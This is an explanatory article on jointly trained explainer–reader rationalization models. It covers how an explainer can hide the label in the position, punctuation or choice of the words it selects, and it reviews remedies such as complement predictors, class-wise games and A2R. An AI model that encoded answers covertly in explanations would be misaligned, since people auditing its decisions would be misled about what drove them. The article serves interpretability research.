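# How jointly trained explainers hide answers in the form of their explanations

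## How an explainer and a reader are trained together

Some machine-learning systems pair two models, an explainer and a reader. The explainer takes an input, such as a product review, and selects or writes an explanation. The reader receives only the explanation and must recover the answer from it, for example whether the review was favourable. In joint training, engineers update the two models together and score both on the reader's success. The rationale is that if the reader can get the answer from the explanation alone, the explanation ought to contain the evidence for it.

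The explainer can also pass the answer on in code, through which words it picks, where those words stand or how it phrases a sentence, and a reader trained alongside it can learn the code. An explanation encodes the answer when its form, or the way the explainer chose it, predicts the answer beyond what its content supports. Later work on image classifiers formally defined this idea. Researchers have found encoding, or tested for it, in systems that highlight words, systems that mask out pixels, agents that invent their own signals, and language models that describe another model's internal activity in plain text. In the simplest case, the explainer selects words from a text, and the other cases share this structure.

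### Select, then predict

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, set out to make neural networks justify their predictions with pieces of the input text. Their main test used about 1.5 million beer reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, 145 words long on average, whose writers had also given star ratings for look, smell and other aspects. If the system predicts five stars for look, it should also select a rationale, meaning a phrase that supports that rating, such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The training data contains reviews and ratings but doesn't mark the rationales, so the system has to learn to find them itself.

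Write X for the review, a sequence of L words, and Y for its label. One training step then goes as follows.

1. The explainer (Lei and colleagues call it the generator) reads all of X and outputs, for each word, a probability of keeping it.
2. A random draw from those probabilities gives the mask M, a list of L zeros and ones.
3. The mask multiplies the input, word by word, to give the rationale Z = M ⊙ X. Kept words stay and the others turn to zeros.
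4. The reader (the "encoder" in 2016, usually the "predictor" since) receives Z and nothing else, and predicts Y.

Both models minimise the same quantity, averaged over the training reviews and over the random draws of M:

$$\ell\big(Y,\ \text{reader}(M \odot X)\big)\;+\;\lambda_1 \sum_t M_t\;+\;\lambda_2 \sum_t |M_t - M_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the prediction loss. Lei and colleagues used the squared error between predicted and true ratings. When the reader predicts a label such as positive or negative, the usual choice is cross-entropy, which penalises the reader for giving the true label a low probability. The second term increases with the number of words kept. The third increases with the number of switches between keeping and dropping words, so it favours unbroken phrases over scattered words.

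The reader learns by ordinary gradient descent. The explainer is harder to train because it samples a zero or one for each word, and gradients can't pass through that sampling step. Lei and colleagues sampled a few masks for each review and adjusted the explainer's parameters to make low-loss masks more probable. Later systems often use a smooth approximation instead. Both methods train the explainer only on the reader's error and a penalty for long or fragmented selections, so it gets no signal about whether a mask makes a good explanation.

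The design is still in use. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) apply it to film reviews and photographs with modern transformer networks. They say it guarantees that the selected features are the ones the prediction is based on.

The select-then-predict design appealed to researchers from the start because it guarantees that the reader cannot use a word it never sees. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this guarantee the "certification of exclusion". In *ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) describe models as faithful by construction if they pass on only extracted snippets. The main alternative was to read an explanation off a network's attention weights, the numbers that set how heavily it draws on each word, but a word with a low weight can still affect the result.

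The early results were good too. Lei and colleagues tested their explainer on 994 reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect. For appearance, the explainer kept only 14% of the text, and 96% of the words it kept were in the sentences marked for that aspect. An attention-based model reached 81% and a simpler word-pair classifier 38%.

But the certificate covers only the reader. The explainer processes the whole review, so an unselected word can influence which words it selects. If the reader gets information from which words were selected, the unselected word has contributed to the prediction.

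### A code in two beer reviews

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives the standard example. Suppose the explainer keeps only the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. In the two invented reviews below, a dot replaces each word the mask removed.

| Review | Label | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|
| The colour is a dull brown, with no head and no lacing at all. | negative | The · · · · · · · · · · · · · |
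| The colour is a bright amber, with a thick head that lasted all evening. | positive | · · · · · · · · · · · · · evening |

The reader can label every review correctly by treating a word from the front as negative and a word from the back as positive. But the word "The" is no reason to think a beer looks bad, and the positive review also begins with it.

The explainer can do this because it has the full text. If the text determines the label, a large enough explainer can work out the label and then choose a mask that signals it. The explanation doesn't show the words the explainer used to work out the label ("dull", "no head").

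This arrangement even scores better on the training objective than a sensible one, because the objective penalizes each kept word. The code keeps one word per review. A rationale that a person would accept for the first review, such as "dull brown, with no head", keeps five and doesn't improve accuracy.

In the formula above, the removed words leave zeros behind, so the reader can see where the kept word stood. Dai and Goebel's networks also add position information after the masking step. Closing up the gaps to hide the positions would break this particular code, but an explainer could still encode the answer in the number of words it keeps. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe an explainer that keeps the first word of a positive text and the first two words of a negative one, so the reader can get the answer by counting.

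### How much a mask can carry

An explainer that must keep exactly k words out of L has "L choose k" masks to pick from, so its choice can carry up to

$$\log_2 \binom{L}{k}\ \text{bits.}$$

Keeping 1 word out of 100 allows about 6.6 bits. Keeping 10 out of 100 allows about 44. A positive-or-negative label needs one.

For the beer reviews, 14% of 145 words is about 20 words, and the choice of which 20 can carry roughly 80 bits. The penalty for breaks reduces that amount. Even if all 20 words had to form a single run, the run could start at 126 different places, and the choice among them would still carry about 7 bits. No ordinary limit on length prevents the explainer from encoding a two-way label in its choice of words, because that takes only two possible masks, and an explainer needs at least two to make any selection.

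These figures are upper limits, and a trained pair may use much less. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested this by training a separate network on the masks alone, without the words. For a model of Lei and colleagues' type on film reviews, the network predicted the model's decision 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. On a set of clinical-trial reports, it did no better than chance. The film-review result shows that the masks contained information about the label. Jacovi and Goldberg rightly do not take it as proof that the reader used that information, since favourable and unfavourable reviews may simply have their telling phrases in different places.

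### Sufficient for whom?

What the prediction loss rewards has a name, sufficiency. A rationale is sufficient if it predicts the label as well as the whole input does. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* writes this as

$$p(Y \mid Z) = p(Y \mid X).$$

The first-word/last-word scheme passes this test. The example assumes that the full text of the first beer review leaves no doubt about the label, so the probability of "negative" given the whole review is 1. The probability of "negative" given the rationale is also 1, because only negative reviews reach the reader with their first word kept. The two probabilities are equal for every other review too, and each rationale is only one word long. The scheme therefore meets both of Lei and colleagues' demands, that a rationale be short and that it be sufficient.

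The definition also fails when the label is uncertain. If the full text makes "negative" only 70% likely, the rationale has to convey 70%, and the explainer can encode that too through its choice of which word to keep. If it keeps one word of a 100-word text, it has 100 positions to choose from, enough to convey the probability to about the nearest percentage point.

In its ideal form, the design looks for the mask that maximises the mutual information between Z and Y, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The problem is that mutual information counts every kind of dependence alike, so it makes no difference to the total whether the label shows in the meaning of the kept words or in their position. The usual benchmark scores for sufficiency don't solve this problem either. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*,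 raised a model's sufficiency score dramatically without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs.

An explanation can also be sufficient only for a reader who knows the scheme. A person given the word "evening" could not recover the label. *The Explanation Game* (2020) measures that kind of gap. A classifier judged whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. An explainer picked a few words from the first sentence, and a reader had to recover the classifier's verdict from those words and the second sentence. With three standard explainers, none of them trained jointly with a reader, machine readers succeeded 73 to 77% of the time and human readers 66 to 73%. With a jointly trained explainer, the machine reader's success rate rose to 93.5%, while the human readers' rate fell to 58%.

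This happened even though the explainer could not use function words such as "the" and was given the classifier's prediction only part of the time during training. Both the machine and the human readers received the words without their order, so position cannot explain the gap. A private code in the choice of words would produce this result, but so would patterns in the data that a machine detects and people miss. On film reviews, the same method left almost no gap, with the machine scoring 98.5% and the humans 97%, so joint training does not always produce a code.

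### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced a prediction, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. In the paper's example, a judge consults a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of how the model reached its forecast.

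As Jacovi and Goldberg point out in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, the literature counted a rationale as faithful if the highlighted text was provably the reader's only input. The single word "The" passes that test. It fails the fuller definition because the prediction came from "dull" and "no head", and the rationale shows neither. The narrow test misses this because it checks only what the reader received, not how the explainer chose it.

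"The" is an implausible reason for a verdict, so a person who saw it would notice that something was wrong. Zheng and colleagues show how easily an explainer can avoid raising that suspicion. An ordinary black-box classifier first judges the whole text. The explainer then keeps the three most positive words if the verdict was positive, or the three most negative if it was negative, and the reader learns to repeat the verdict from those words. The output looks like a sensible list of reasons, but the classifier made its decision before the explainer picked any words, and the list may leave out whatever determined the verdict.

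The 96% that Lei and colleagues reported is agreement with human markings, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. An explainer could stay inside the right sentence and still signal the label by which word it keeps. Measuring faithfulness directly is harder because nobody can observe a network's reasoning and compare it with the explanation. Researchers rely on indirect tests, which can disagree with one another, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

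### No intention required

Papers on these systems often say that the two models "collude". The word describes the result and should not be taken to imply a plan. Jacovi and Goldberg call the code an "unintentional" exploit and a perfectly valid course for training to take.

A code can start by accident. Early in training the explainer's choices are close to arbitrary, and some meaningless feature, such as a word near the front, may turn up slightly more often in the rationales of negative reviews. The feature is unrelated to the label in the full reviews, but the explainer's selection has created a correlation in the rationales, as *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains. Gradient descent then trains the reader to use this correlation. Masks with the feature now produce lower error, so the next update makes the explainer choose them more often,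 and the correlation grows. Every step lowers the loss, and no term in the objective penalizes a code.

Real training runs have produced results very close to the textbook example. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) trained an explainer to select whole sentences from beer, hotel and other reviews. In most cases they saw degeneration, the field's term for encoding in text rationales. When trained long enough, the explainer picked the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other.

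## Text rationales that signal the label by punctuation and position

Mo Yu, Shiyu Chang, Yang Zhang and Tommi Jaakkola invented the first-word/last-word example for *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the 2019 paper that introduced the term degeneration. They were criticising the design in a 2016 paper that Jaakkola had co-written. They defined a rationale as degenerate when it encodes the probability of the label through trivial information, such as punctuation or position, instead of containing the words that explain the label. They then looked for degeneration in a trained system.

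### Colour words as a code

Yu and colleagues extracted the passages about appearance from the beer reviews, counted scores above 0.5 as positive, and trained a system like Lei and colleagues' on those passages. They penalised rationales that had more than three separate pieces or more than 20% of the words.

One negative review called the beer cloudy and yellow, compared it to swamp water, and complained that it had no head and no lacing (the foam that clings to the glass). The explainer kept "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". A positive review praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", but the explainer kept only "dark-brown/black color".

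Most appearance passages start with the colour, so the explainer nearly always has a colour word to pick. Yu and colleagues suspected that it used some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. They also pointed to the accuracy on held-out reviews, which was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text. A code fitted to the training reviews would carry over poorly to new ones.

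This evidence is suggestive at best. Yu and colleagues did not report which colours went with which label, and a reviewer might actually give a beer a lower score for being a washed-out yellow. Short rationales can also reduce accuracy simply by omitting evidence, although the remedy described below reached 80.4% accuracy on the same task with rationales such as "huge tan" and "thick lacing".

Jacovi and Goldberg tested for punctuation codes more directly. They trained a small network to predict the system's decision using only the rationale's length and its counts of commas, full stops, dashes, brackets, capital letters and a few other symbols. For comparison, they did the same with the full text. For a model like Lei and colleagues', the rationale features predicted the decision 57.8% of the time on film reviews, compared with 51.2% for the full-text features. The figures were 46.8% and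 41.4% on news topics, and 60.4% and 56.4% on electronics reviews. For FRESH, which trains the explainer and the reader separately, the rationale features did only one or two percentage points better than the full-text features on these datasets.

So the selection step added some information about the decision, and joint training seems to have added more. But the effects are small, and they don't show that the reader used the information. Liu and colleagues give a more blatant example, in which the explainer selected only a full stop from a positive beer review, though they describe the example as cherry-picked.

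### Giving the explainer a predicted label

Yu and colleagues also wanted to fix a different weakness in the 2016 design. The explainer has to justify a label it hasn't been given, so it may select misleading words. With their "introspective" explainer, an ordinary classifier first reads the whole text and predicts a label. The explainer then receives both the text and the predicted label, and chooses the mask.

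This improved accuracy but made the explanations worse. On full beer reviews, with about 10% of the words kept, the reader's accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, almost as high as that of a classifier given the full text. The share of kept words that came from sentences people had marked dropped from 86% to 68%.

The explainer no longer has to find evidence to lower the loss, because it already has the label and can signal it to the reader with any two distinguishable marks, such as a full stop for positive and a comma for negative. From the swamp-water review, the introspective explainer kept ". looks", "no" and "no". The problem gets worse as the classifier improves, because passing on a more accurate prediction lowers the loss further.

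To measure how much evidence the rationales missed, Yu and colleagues trained a separate model on the words the explainer had left out. On the appearance passages, this model predicted the label correctly 85.8% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the reader using the rationale, so most of the evidence was still in the discarded text.

### A third model reads the words left out

Their remedy is to include this extra model in training. R is the rationale, and its complement, Rᶜ = (1 − M) ⊙ X, contains the words left out. One training step goes as follows.

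1. The explainer chooses a mask, which splits the text into R and Rᶜ.
2. The reader predicts the label from R. Its own update lowers its loss, L_p.
3. The third model, called the complement predictor, predicts the label from Rᶜ. Its update lowers its loss, L_c.
4. The explainer's update favours masks that make L_p low and L_c high.

The reader and the explainer still cooperate, but the explainer and the third model now have opposing objectives. Carton, Mei and Resnick had independently proposed a similar game in 2018 for finding personal attacks in social media posts, though they weren't trying to prevent degeneration.

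The aim is a property that Yu and colleagues call comprehensiveness:

$$H(Y \mid R^c) \;\ge\; H(Y \mid R) + h$$

Here H(Y | R) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once R is known, and h is a margin that the engineers choose. The condition requires the left-out words to be clearly less informative than the rationale. The first-word/last-word code fails this condition because the rationale and the rest of the review each determine the label, so both entropies are close to zero and the gap between them is smaller than h.

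The explainer minimises this combined loss:

$$L_p \;+\; \lambda_g \max\{L_p - L_c + h,\ 0\} \;+\; \lambda_s L_{\text{length}} \;+\; \lambda_b L_{\text{breaks}}$$

The second term enforces comprehensiveness. Suppose h is 0.5, the reader's loss is 0.1 and the third model's loss is 0.2. The term is then 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.4. If the explainer moves "dull" and "no head" into the rationale and the third model's loss rises to 0.65, the sum is negative and the penalty disappears. The last two terms penalize keeping more than a set number of words or breaking the rationale into too many pieces.

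Theorem 1 in the paper states that a masking rule attains the lowest possible combined loss if it is sufficient and comprehensive and stays within the limits on length and breaks. The proof relies on the reader and the third model being powerful enough for their losses to equal the two conditional entropies. Sufficiency then makes the first term as low as it can be, comprehensiveness makes the second term zero, and staying within the limits makes the other two zero. So if such a rule exists, the first-word/last-word code can't be optimal, because its second term stays above zero.

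The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a rule exists. If the evidence in a review is spread over more words than the limit allows, no mask can satisfy all the conditions. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training, in which three networks adjust to one another in small steps, will reach the optimum.

The condition also has a gap, because it restricts only what the explainer leaves out. A rationale could contain all the evidence plus a code, and the reader could rely on the code alone. Zheng and colleagues make this objection with their cue of one opening word or two. The explainer adds the cue to a full set of reasons, which makes it harder for a person to notice.

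Training might eliminate that cue. Removed words leave gaps in the complement too, so the third model could learn to count the gaps at the start of the text. It would have more trouble with a code that depends on which of two similar words the explainer kept, because a gap doesn't show which word was there.

### How well the remedy worked

Yu and colleagues tested the remedy on the beer appearance passages and on SemEval 2010 Task 8, in which a model reads a sentence and uses one of 19 labels to name the relation between two marked entities, such as cause and effect. Rationales averaged eight words for the beer passages and six for the SemEval sentences. The table gives the percentage of labels the models predicted correctly. A good system has high accuracy when predicting from the rationale and low accuracy when predicting from the words left out.

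| System | Beer, from rationale | Beer, from words left out | Relations, from rationale | Relations, from words left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer and reader | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| The same with the third model | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Introspective explainer and reader | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| The same with the third model | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

The third model made a large difference to the introspective explainer. On the full beer reviews, it also raised the overlap with human markings from 68% back to 86%, while accuracy fell by about one point. It helped the ordinary explainer only slightly on the beer passages. There, the accuracy of predicting the label from the left-out words fell by 1.4 points to about 73%, when chance is about 50%, so the explainer was still leaving a good deal of evidence outside the rationale.

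Two human evaluators then read beer passages with the rationale words blanked out. They guessed the sentiment, then reported whether they had enough clues or were guessing at random. With the introspective three-model system, they reported random guesses for 54.0% of the passages, and their accuracy was 58.0%. With the original two-model system, the figures were 43.5% and 63.5%. Blanking out the new system's rationales therefore removed more of the evidence, though again not all of it.

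Yu and colleagues expected few visible cases of degeneration on the relation task because the system had 19 labels to convey, but they found several. In a sentence about bird flu viruses causing human infections, the two-model system left out "infections", one of the two entities it was supposed to relate. The three-model system kept both. In another sentence, about working for a software company to pay off college loans, the three-model system kept "working" and "loans" as well as the two entities, though the entities alone would have been enough. Yu and colleagues suspected that such words happen to correlate with the labels in this dataset. A system trained for comprehensiveness will select any word that helps to predict the label, whether or not the word is a reason for it.

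Later results are mixed. Plyler and Chi added the third model to their sentence-selecting system and compared versions with and without it on eight datasets. With it, the selected sentence matched the reference markings more often on three datasets and less often on five. On beer appearance, precision rose from 47.5% to 56.4%, and on hotel location it fell from 71.0% to 60.3%. Each figure averages only three runs, and some runs differed widely.

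The comparison also can't show how often the third model prevents a code. Plyler and Chi screened out degenerate models by rejecting any saved version in which the positions of the selected sentences differed too much between the two labels. Their need for this screen suggests that position codes are a problem in practice. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) says the three-model game solves only "in part" the problem of an explainer that sends the reader an encoded message.

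Comprehensiveness has lasted longer as a score. Evaluators delete the rationale from the text and measure how far the predicted probability falls. *This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a fall of 19 percentage points on film reviews for a model like Lei and colleagues', and 53 points for its own model, which classifies a text by comparing it with typical examples. The remaining words apparently still contained much of the information the first model needed.

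### Selecting evidence for the wrong label

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), by the same four researchers, takes a different approach. It trains explainers to find evidence for each label, including the wrong one, so a code stops being useful because another explainer can copy it. For one positive beer review, the system selected "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as evidence for the positive label and "really light body like water" as evidence for the negative one.

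For the label "positive", one explainer selects evidence for that label from positive reviews. A second explainer selects words from negative reviews that look like evidence for "positive". The reader receives one rationale at a time and estimates whether it came from a positive review. Training rewards each explainer when the reader attributes its rationales to positive reviews, which is correct for the first explainer and wrong for the second. Another set of two explainers and a reader handles the label "negative" in the same way.

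Now suppose the first explainer adopts a code and selects a full stop from every positive review. Negative reviews contain full stops too, so the second explainer can do exactly the same. The reader can no longer tell the two apart, and the code is useless. Real evidence is harder to copy because the second explainer can select only words that its reviews contain. Chang and colleagues show that its best response for each word i is

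$$q_i = \min\{p_i,\ Q_i\}$$

where pᵢ is how often the word appears in the first explainer's rationales, qᵢ how often it appears in the second's, and Qᵢ how often it occurs in the second explainer's reviews at all. If "excellent" occurs in 20% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones, the first explainer can select it 20% of the time and the second can match only 2%. The first explainer therefore does best with words that are much more common in reviews with its own label.

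Chang and colleagues conclude that their system "will not suffer from degeneration", but their proof covers a much simpler situation. It treats a text as an unordered collection of words that occur independently, and assumes that the second explainer and the reader always respond optimally. An unordered collection has no positions, so the theorem doesn't cover the first-word/last-word code. The reasoning still extends to it informally, since every review has a first and a last word that the second explainer can copy. But during training the second explainer may lag behind, and the first can benefit from a code until the second catches up.

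Copying also can't remove a word that merely correlates with the label. If yellow beers get worse reviews, "yellow" is more common in negative reviews, and the second explainer can't fully match it. The game would discourage an arbitrary split of the colour words, but not the selection of "yellow" because of this correlation.

The paper compares rationales with human markings but does not test degeneration itself. Its method did best in five of six tests on beer and hotel reviews. The exception was beer aroma, where its precision was 50%, against 71% for Lei and colleagues' method. Chang and colleagues suggest that the marked aroma passages often mix praise and complaint, so a method that selects evidence for only one side will miss part of them.

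A later experiment supports the idea that codes are easy to copy. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alongside an ordinary explainer and reader. For each review, the attacker selected text that would make the reader predict the opposite label. For example, if the reader has learned that a full stop means positive, the attacker can make it misread a negative review by selecting a full stop. The attacker succeeded at a high rate on all three beer datasets. Some successes could have come from mixed reviews that contain evidence for both labels. But when Liu and colleagues also trained the reader to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, the success rate fell to around 50%, and the explainer's rationales overlapped more with human markings. This suggests that the attacker had not mainly been finding real evidence.

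### Are these models faithful by construction?

These remedies don't settle how much it matters that select-then-predict rationales are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the rationales are faithful in the usual narrow sense, but argue that a rationale can meet that standard and still be useless as an explanation. They use the term "Trojan explanation" for a rationale that carries information in a way its human reader wouldn't expect. Missing words can even signal the label. If the explainer includes negative words whenever it can't call a review positive, the predictor can infer from their absence that the review is positive.

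They also describe a failure called the "dominant selector", in which the signal is an ordinary word instead of a strange symbol. Imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was "only disappointed" that it was so short. The explainer has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it chooses a negative label. It has also learned to imitate human highlights, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason. It therefore passes on "disappointed", and the reader predicts "negative". The highlighted word makes the error look like an innocent mistake and hides the prejudice that caused it.

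If the system highlights only "nice" in a long product review, a person who wants to challenge the decision cannot tell from the highlight whether the comments about price or sturdiness affected it.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that a model makes its decision from the full text before an explainer selects words. The system then checks that the same model reaches the same decision from those words alone. The explainer can't influence the original decision, so encoding the label in its selection would have no benefit. The check guarantees only that the selected words support the decision, and the model may have relied on others.

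Zheng and colleagues agree about the fault but reject this solution. They point out that a model that normally reads whole sentences may respond arbitrarily to fragments, so the check may mean little. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this by including randomly masked texts in the model's training. Zheng and colleagues would keep the original order, with the rationale before the prediction, and require that people be able to understand how the explainer chooses. The reader is already accepted as a black box, meaning that its workings are opaque, and they ask which part of the system is interpretable if the explainer is one too.

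They tested how well people can understand an explainer by replacing single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "piece" with "slice". When the system's prediction stayed the same, the rationale still changed in 23% of cases for a model of Lei and colleagues' type and in 34% for a newer, more accurate one. In the newer model, most of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten of the models' decisions and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, which is about chance. This shows that people can't predict the explainer's choices, but it doesn't show that the explainer uses a code, since an explainer without one could be just as erratic.

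Defenders of the design point to its guarantee that the reader receives only the rationale. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) treats this as enough to make the interpretation faithful. Liu and colleagues call it a unique advantage. They accept that codes occur and that earlier remedies sometimes fail, but they see the codes as a bias that the explainer introduces into the training data and that better training can correct.

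Liu and colleagues also define the goal differently, saying a rationale should show which part of a text is responsible for its label, whatever model reads it, rather than explain one system's output. On that view, agreement with human markings is the right test, and the explainer's inner workings matter much less. This is a fair answer for studying or cleaning a dataset, but it doesn't help someone challenging a decision, who needs to know what that particular system relied on.

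## Why the pair settles on bad rationales, and training changes meant to prevent it

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, a later paper by the researchers who introduced the term degeneration, describes a different problem with joint training. It shows that the explainer and reader can get stuck on a poor rationale even when a better one would give a lower loss. The paper calls this interlocking because each model keeps the other from changing.

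### How the two models lock each other in

Suppose a text has two sentences and the explainer must pick one. Sentence 1 is the better evidence, but by chance the explainer starts out always picking sentence 2. The reader then trains on sentence 2 and never learns to use sentence 1. If the explainer later picks sentence 1, the reader predicts badly, and the next update pushes the explainer back to sentence 2. The paper illustrates this with the following losses.

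| | Reader fitted to sentence 1 | Reader fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Explainer picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The lowest loss is 1. But once the pair has reached a loss of 2, it is in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither model can lower the loss by changing alone. If only the explainer switches, the loss rises to 10, and if only the reader switches, it rises to 20.

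A gradual change doesn't help either. If the explainer picks sentence 1 with probability π, a reader fitted to sentence 1 has an average loss of 20 − 19π, and a reader fitted to sentence 2 has an average loss of 2 + 8π. As π rises from 0 to 1, the loss with the better of these two readers climbs from 2 to about 7.3 at π = 2/3, then falls to 1. Gradient descent takes small steps that reduce the loss, so it stays at 2.

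The paper proves a general version of this. Let L(π, θ) be the loss for an explainer with selection probabilities π and a reader with parameters θ, and let L\*(π) be the loss with the best possible reader for that explainer. For any fixed reader, the loss is linear in π, because it is an average over the possible selections weighted by their probabilities. L\* is therefore the minimum of many linear functions, which is always concave:

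$$L^*\big(\beta\pi_1 + (1-\beta)\pi_2\big)\;\ge\;\beta L^*(\pi_1) + (1-\beta)L^*(\pi_2)$$

One reader that handles a mixture of two selection policies does no better, on average, than two readers that each handle one policy. The loss is therefore concave in the explainer's policy, so its low points lie at the ends, where the explainer always makes the same choice. Training can get stuck at the wrong end.

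The theorem shows only that such traps can exist. A straight line is also concave and has no trap. If a single reader could handle both sentences equally well, the loss in the example would fall steadily from 2 to 1. The trap arises because the reader has learned only from what the explainer has shown it.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy*, express this by splitting the prediction loss into two parts:

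$$H_c(Y,\hat Y \mid Z) \;=\; H(Y \mid Z) \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid Z)\,\|\,P(\hat Y \mid Z)\big)$$

The first part is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the rationale Z is known. The second measures how far the reader's predictions Ŷ are from the true probabilities for that rationale. The explainer is trained only on the sum of the two, so the best evidence can score badly just because the reader hasn't been trained on it.

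### Starting from a bad reader

To test the theory, Yu and colleagues deliberately trained the reader on poor evidence first, using only the first sentence of each beer review. That sentence is usually about appearance, so it rarely describes aroma or palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). After 10, 15 or 20 epochs (passes through the training data), they trained the reader jointly with a new explainer, which had to select one sentence as the evidence for the aroma or palate rating.

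They scored the rationales by F1, which combines precision (the share of selected words that people had marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the explainer selected). After 20 epochs of the bad start, the ordinary pair chose the first sentence in 80.5% of the aroma reviews, and its F1 was 11.0 out of 100. For palate, it chose the first sentence every time and its F1 was 0.6. People had marked evidence in the first sentence of only 0.2% of those reviews. Even 10 epochs cut the palate F1 to 5.5.

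In another test, they started each training review with a comma or a full stop, choosing the mark to agree with the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. Real evidence predicts the label better than that, so the explainer had a reason to ignore the marks. But at 80%, the ordinary pair selected the first sentence, which contained the mark, in 99.9% of aroma reviews. The reader had learned to use the easy clue early in training, and the pair never switched to the real evidence.

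These set-ups are artificial, but milder signs of the problem appeared in ordinary training. When the task was aroma or palate, the explainer chose remarks about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews throughout the first seven epochs. Reviewers who like a beer overall tend to like its aroma too, so those remarks are a usable but weaker clue.

### A second reader that sees the whole text

The paper's remedy, A2R (attention-to-rationale), adds a reader that never loses sight of the unselected text. One training step goes as follows.

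1. The explainer gives every part of the text a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. The new reader receives the whole text, with each part weighted accordingly.
3. The ordinary reader receives only the parts with the highest weights, which form the rationale.
4. Both readers learn to predict the label, and a penalty applies when their predictions differ.
5. The explainer learns from the new reader's loss and the penalty, but not from the ordinary reader's own loss.

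After training, only the ordinary reader remains in use, so the final prediction still comes from the selected words alone.

The new reader receives every sentence with at least a small weight, so it can learn that sentence 1 is useful before the explainer settles on sentence 2. Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the loss and the reader, the loss with soft weights is convex, so it has no poor local minimum where training could get stuck. Soft weights alone would make poor explanations, because the reader performs best when it receives some of every sentence, and the less useful sentence can end up with the larger weight. The penalty counteracts this by favouring weights that also work as a hard selection.

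For aroma, A2R raised the F1 from 11.0 to 46.3 with the worst start. For palate, it reached 45.5 after 10 epochs of the bad start and 27.7 after 15, but after 20 it failed as completely as the ordinary pair. Yu and colleagues then removed the penalty, which should have eliminated interlocking, but training still failed. They suspect the reader had become so fixed that its gradients were almost zero.

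The gains were smaller when training began from an ordinary start. F1 rose from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate. It stayed at about 73 for appearance, which showed no severe interlocking. The three-player game, which trains a third model on the words the rationale leaves out, scored about the same as the ordinary pair on aroma and palate.

A2R doesn't penalise a code, however. The new reader receives the explainer's weights, and the explainer could signal the label through them.

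### A trap and a code are different failures

Interlocking and encoding can both produce rationales that are useless to a person, but they need different remedies. A pair trapped by interlocking has a higher loss than it could have, so a luckier start or a better training method would improve both its predictions and its rationales. A perfect code, such as the first-word/last-word scheme, already has the lowest possible prediction loss, so better optimisation won't push the pair away from it.

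The ordinary pair that was trapped on first sentences predicted 75.6% of palate labels correctly, compared with 83.8% from a normal start. In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead planted a code by training the explainer to keep a review's first word if the label was one class and drop it if the label was the other. Once its choice matched the label about 75% of the time, they trained it jointly with a new reader. The pair reached 87.6% accuracy, close to the 90.0% it reached without the planted code, but its F1 fell from 65.5 to 8.8, so accuracy alone would have given little sign of the problem.

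When the planted code matched the label only 63% of the time, the F1 recovered to 43.9, so training can move away from a weak code. A strong code tends to stay, for much the same reason as in interlocking. An explainer can signal the label perfectly by keeping the first word of only the negative reviews, or of only the positive ones, but it conveys nothing if it alternates between the two schemes. The reader learns to rely on whichever scheme gets ahead early.

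Later papers often cite the bad-reader test as evidence that a method prevents degeneration, but it mainly tests whether a method can escape a bad solution. The planted-code test gives more direct evidence about encoding.

### Three ways to keep the reader from overfitting

Wei Liu and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology developed several remedies between 2022 and 2025. Three use different methods to try to keep the reader from depending on patterns specific to one explainer.

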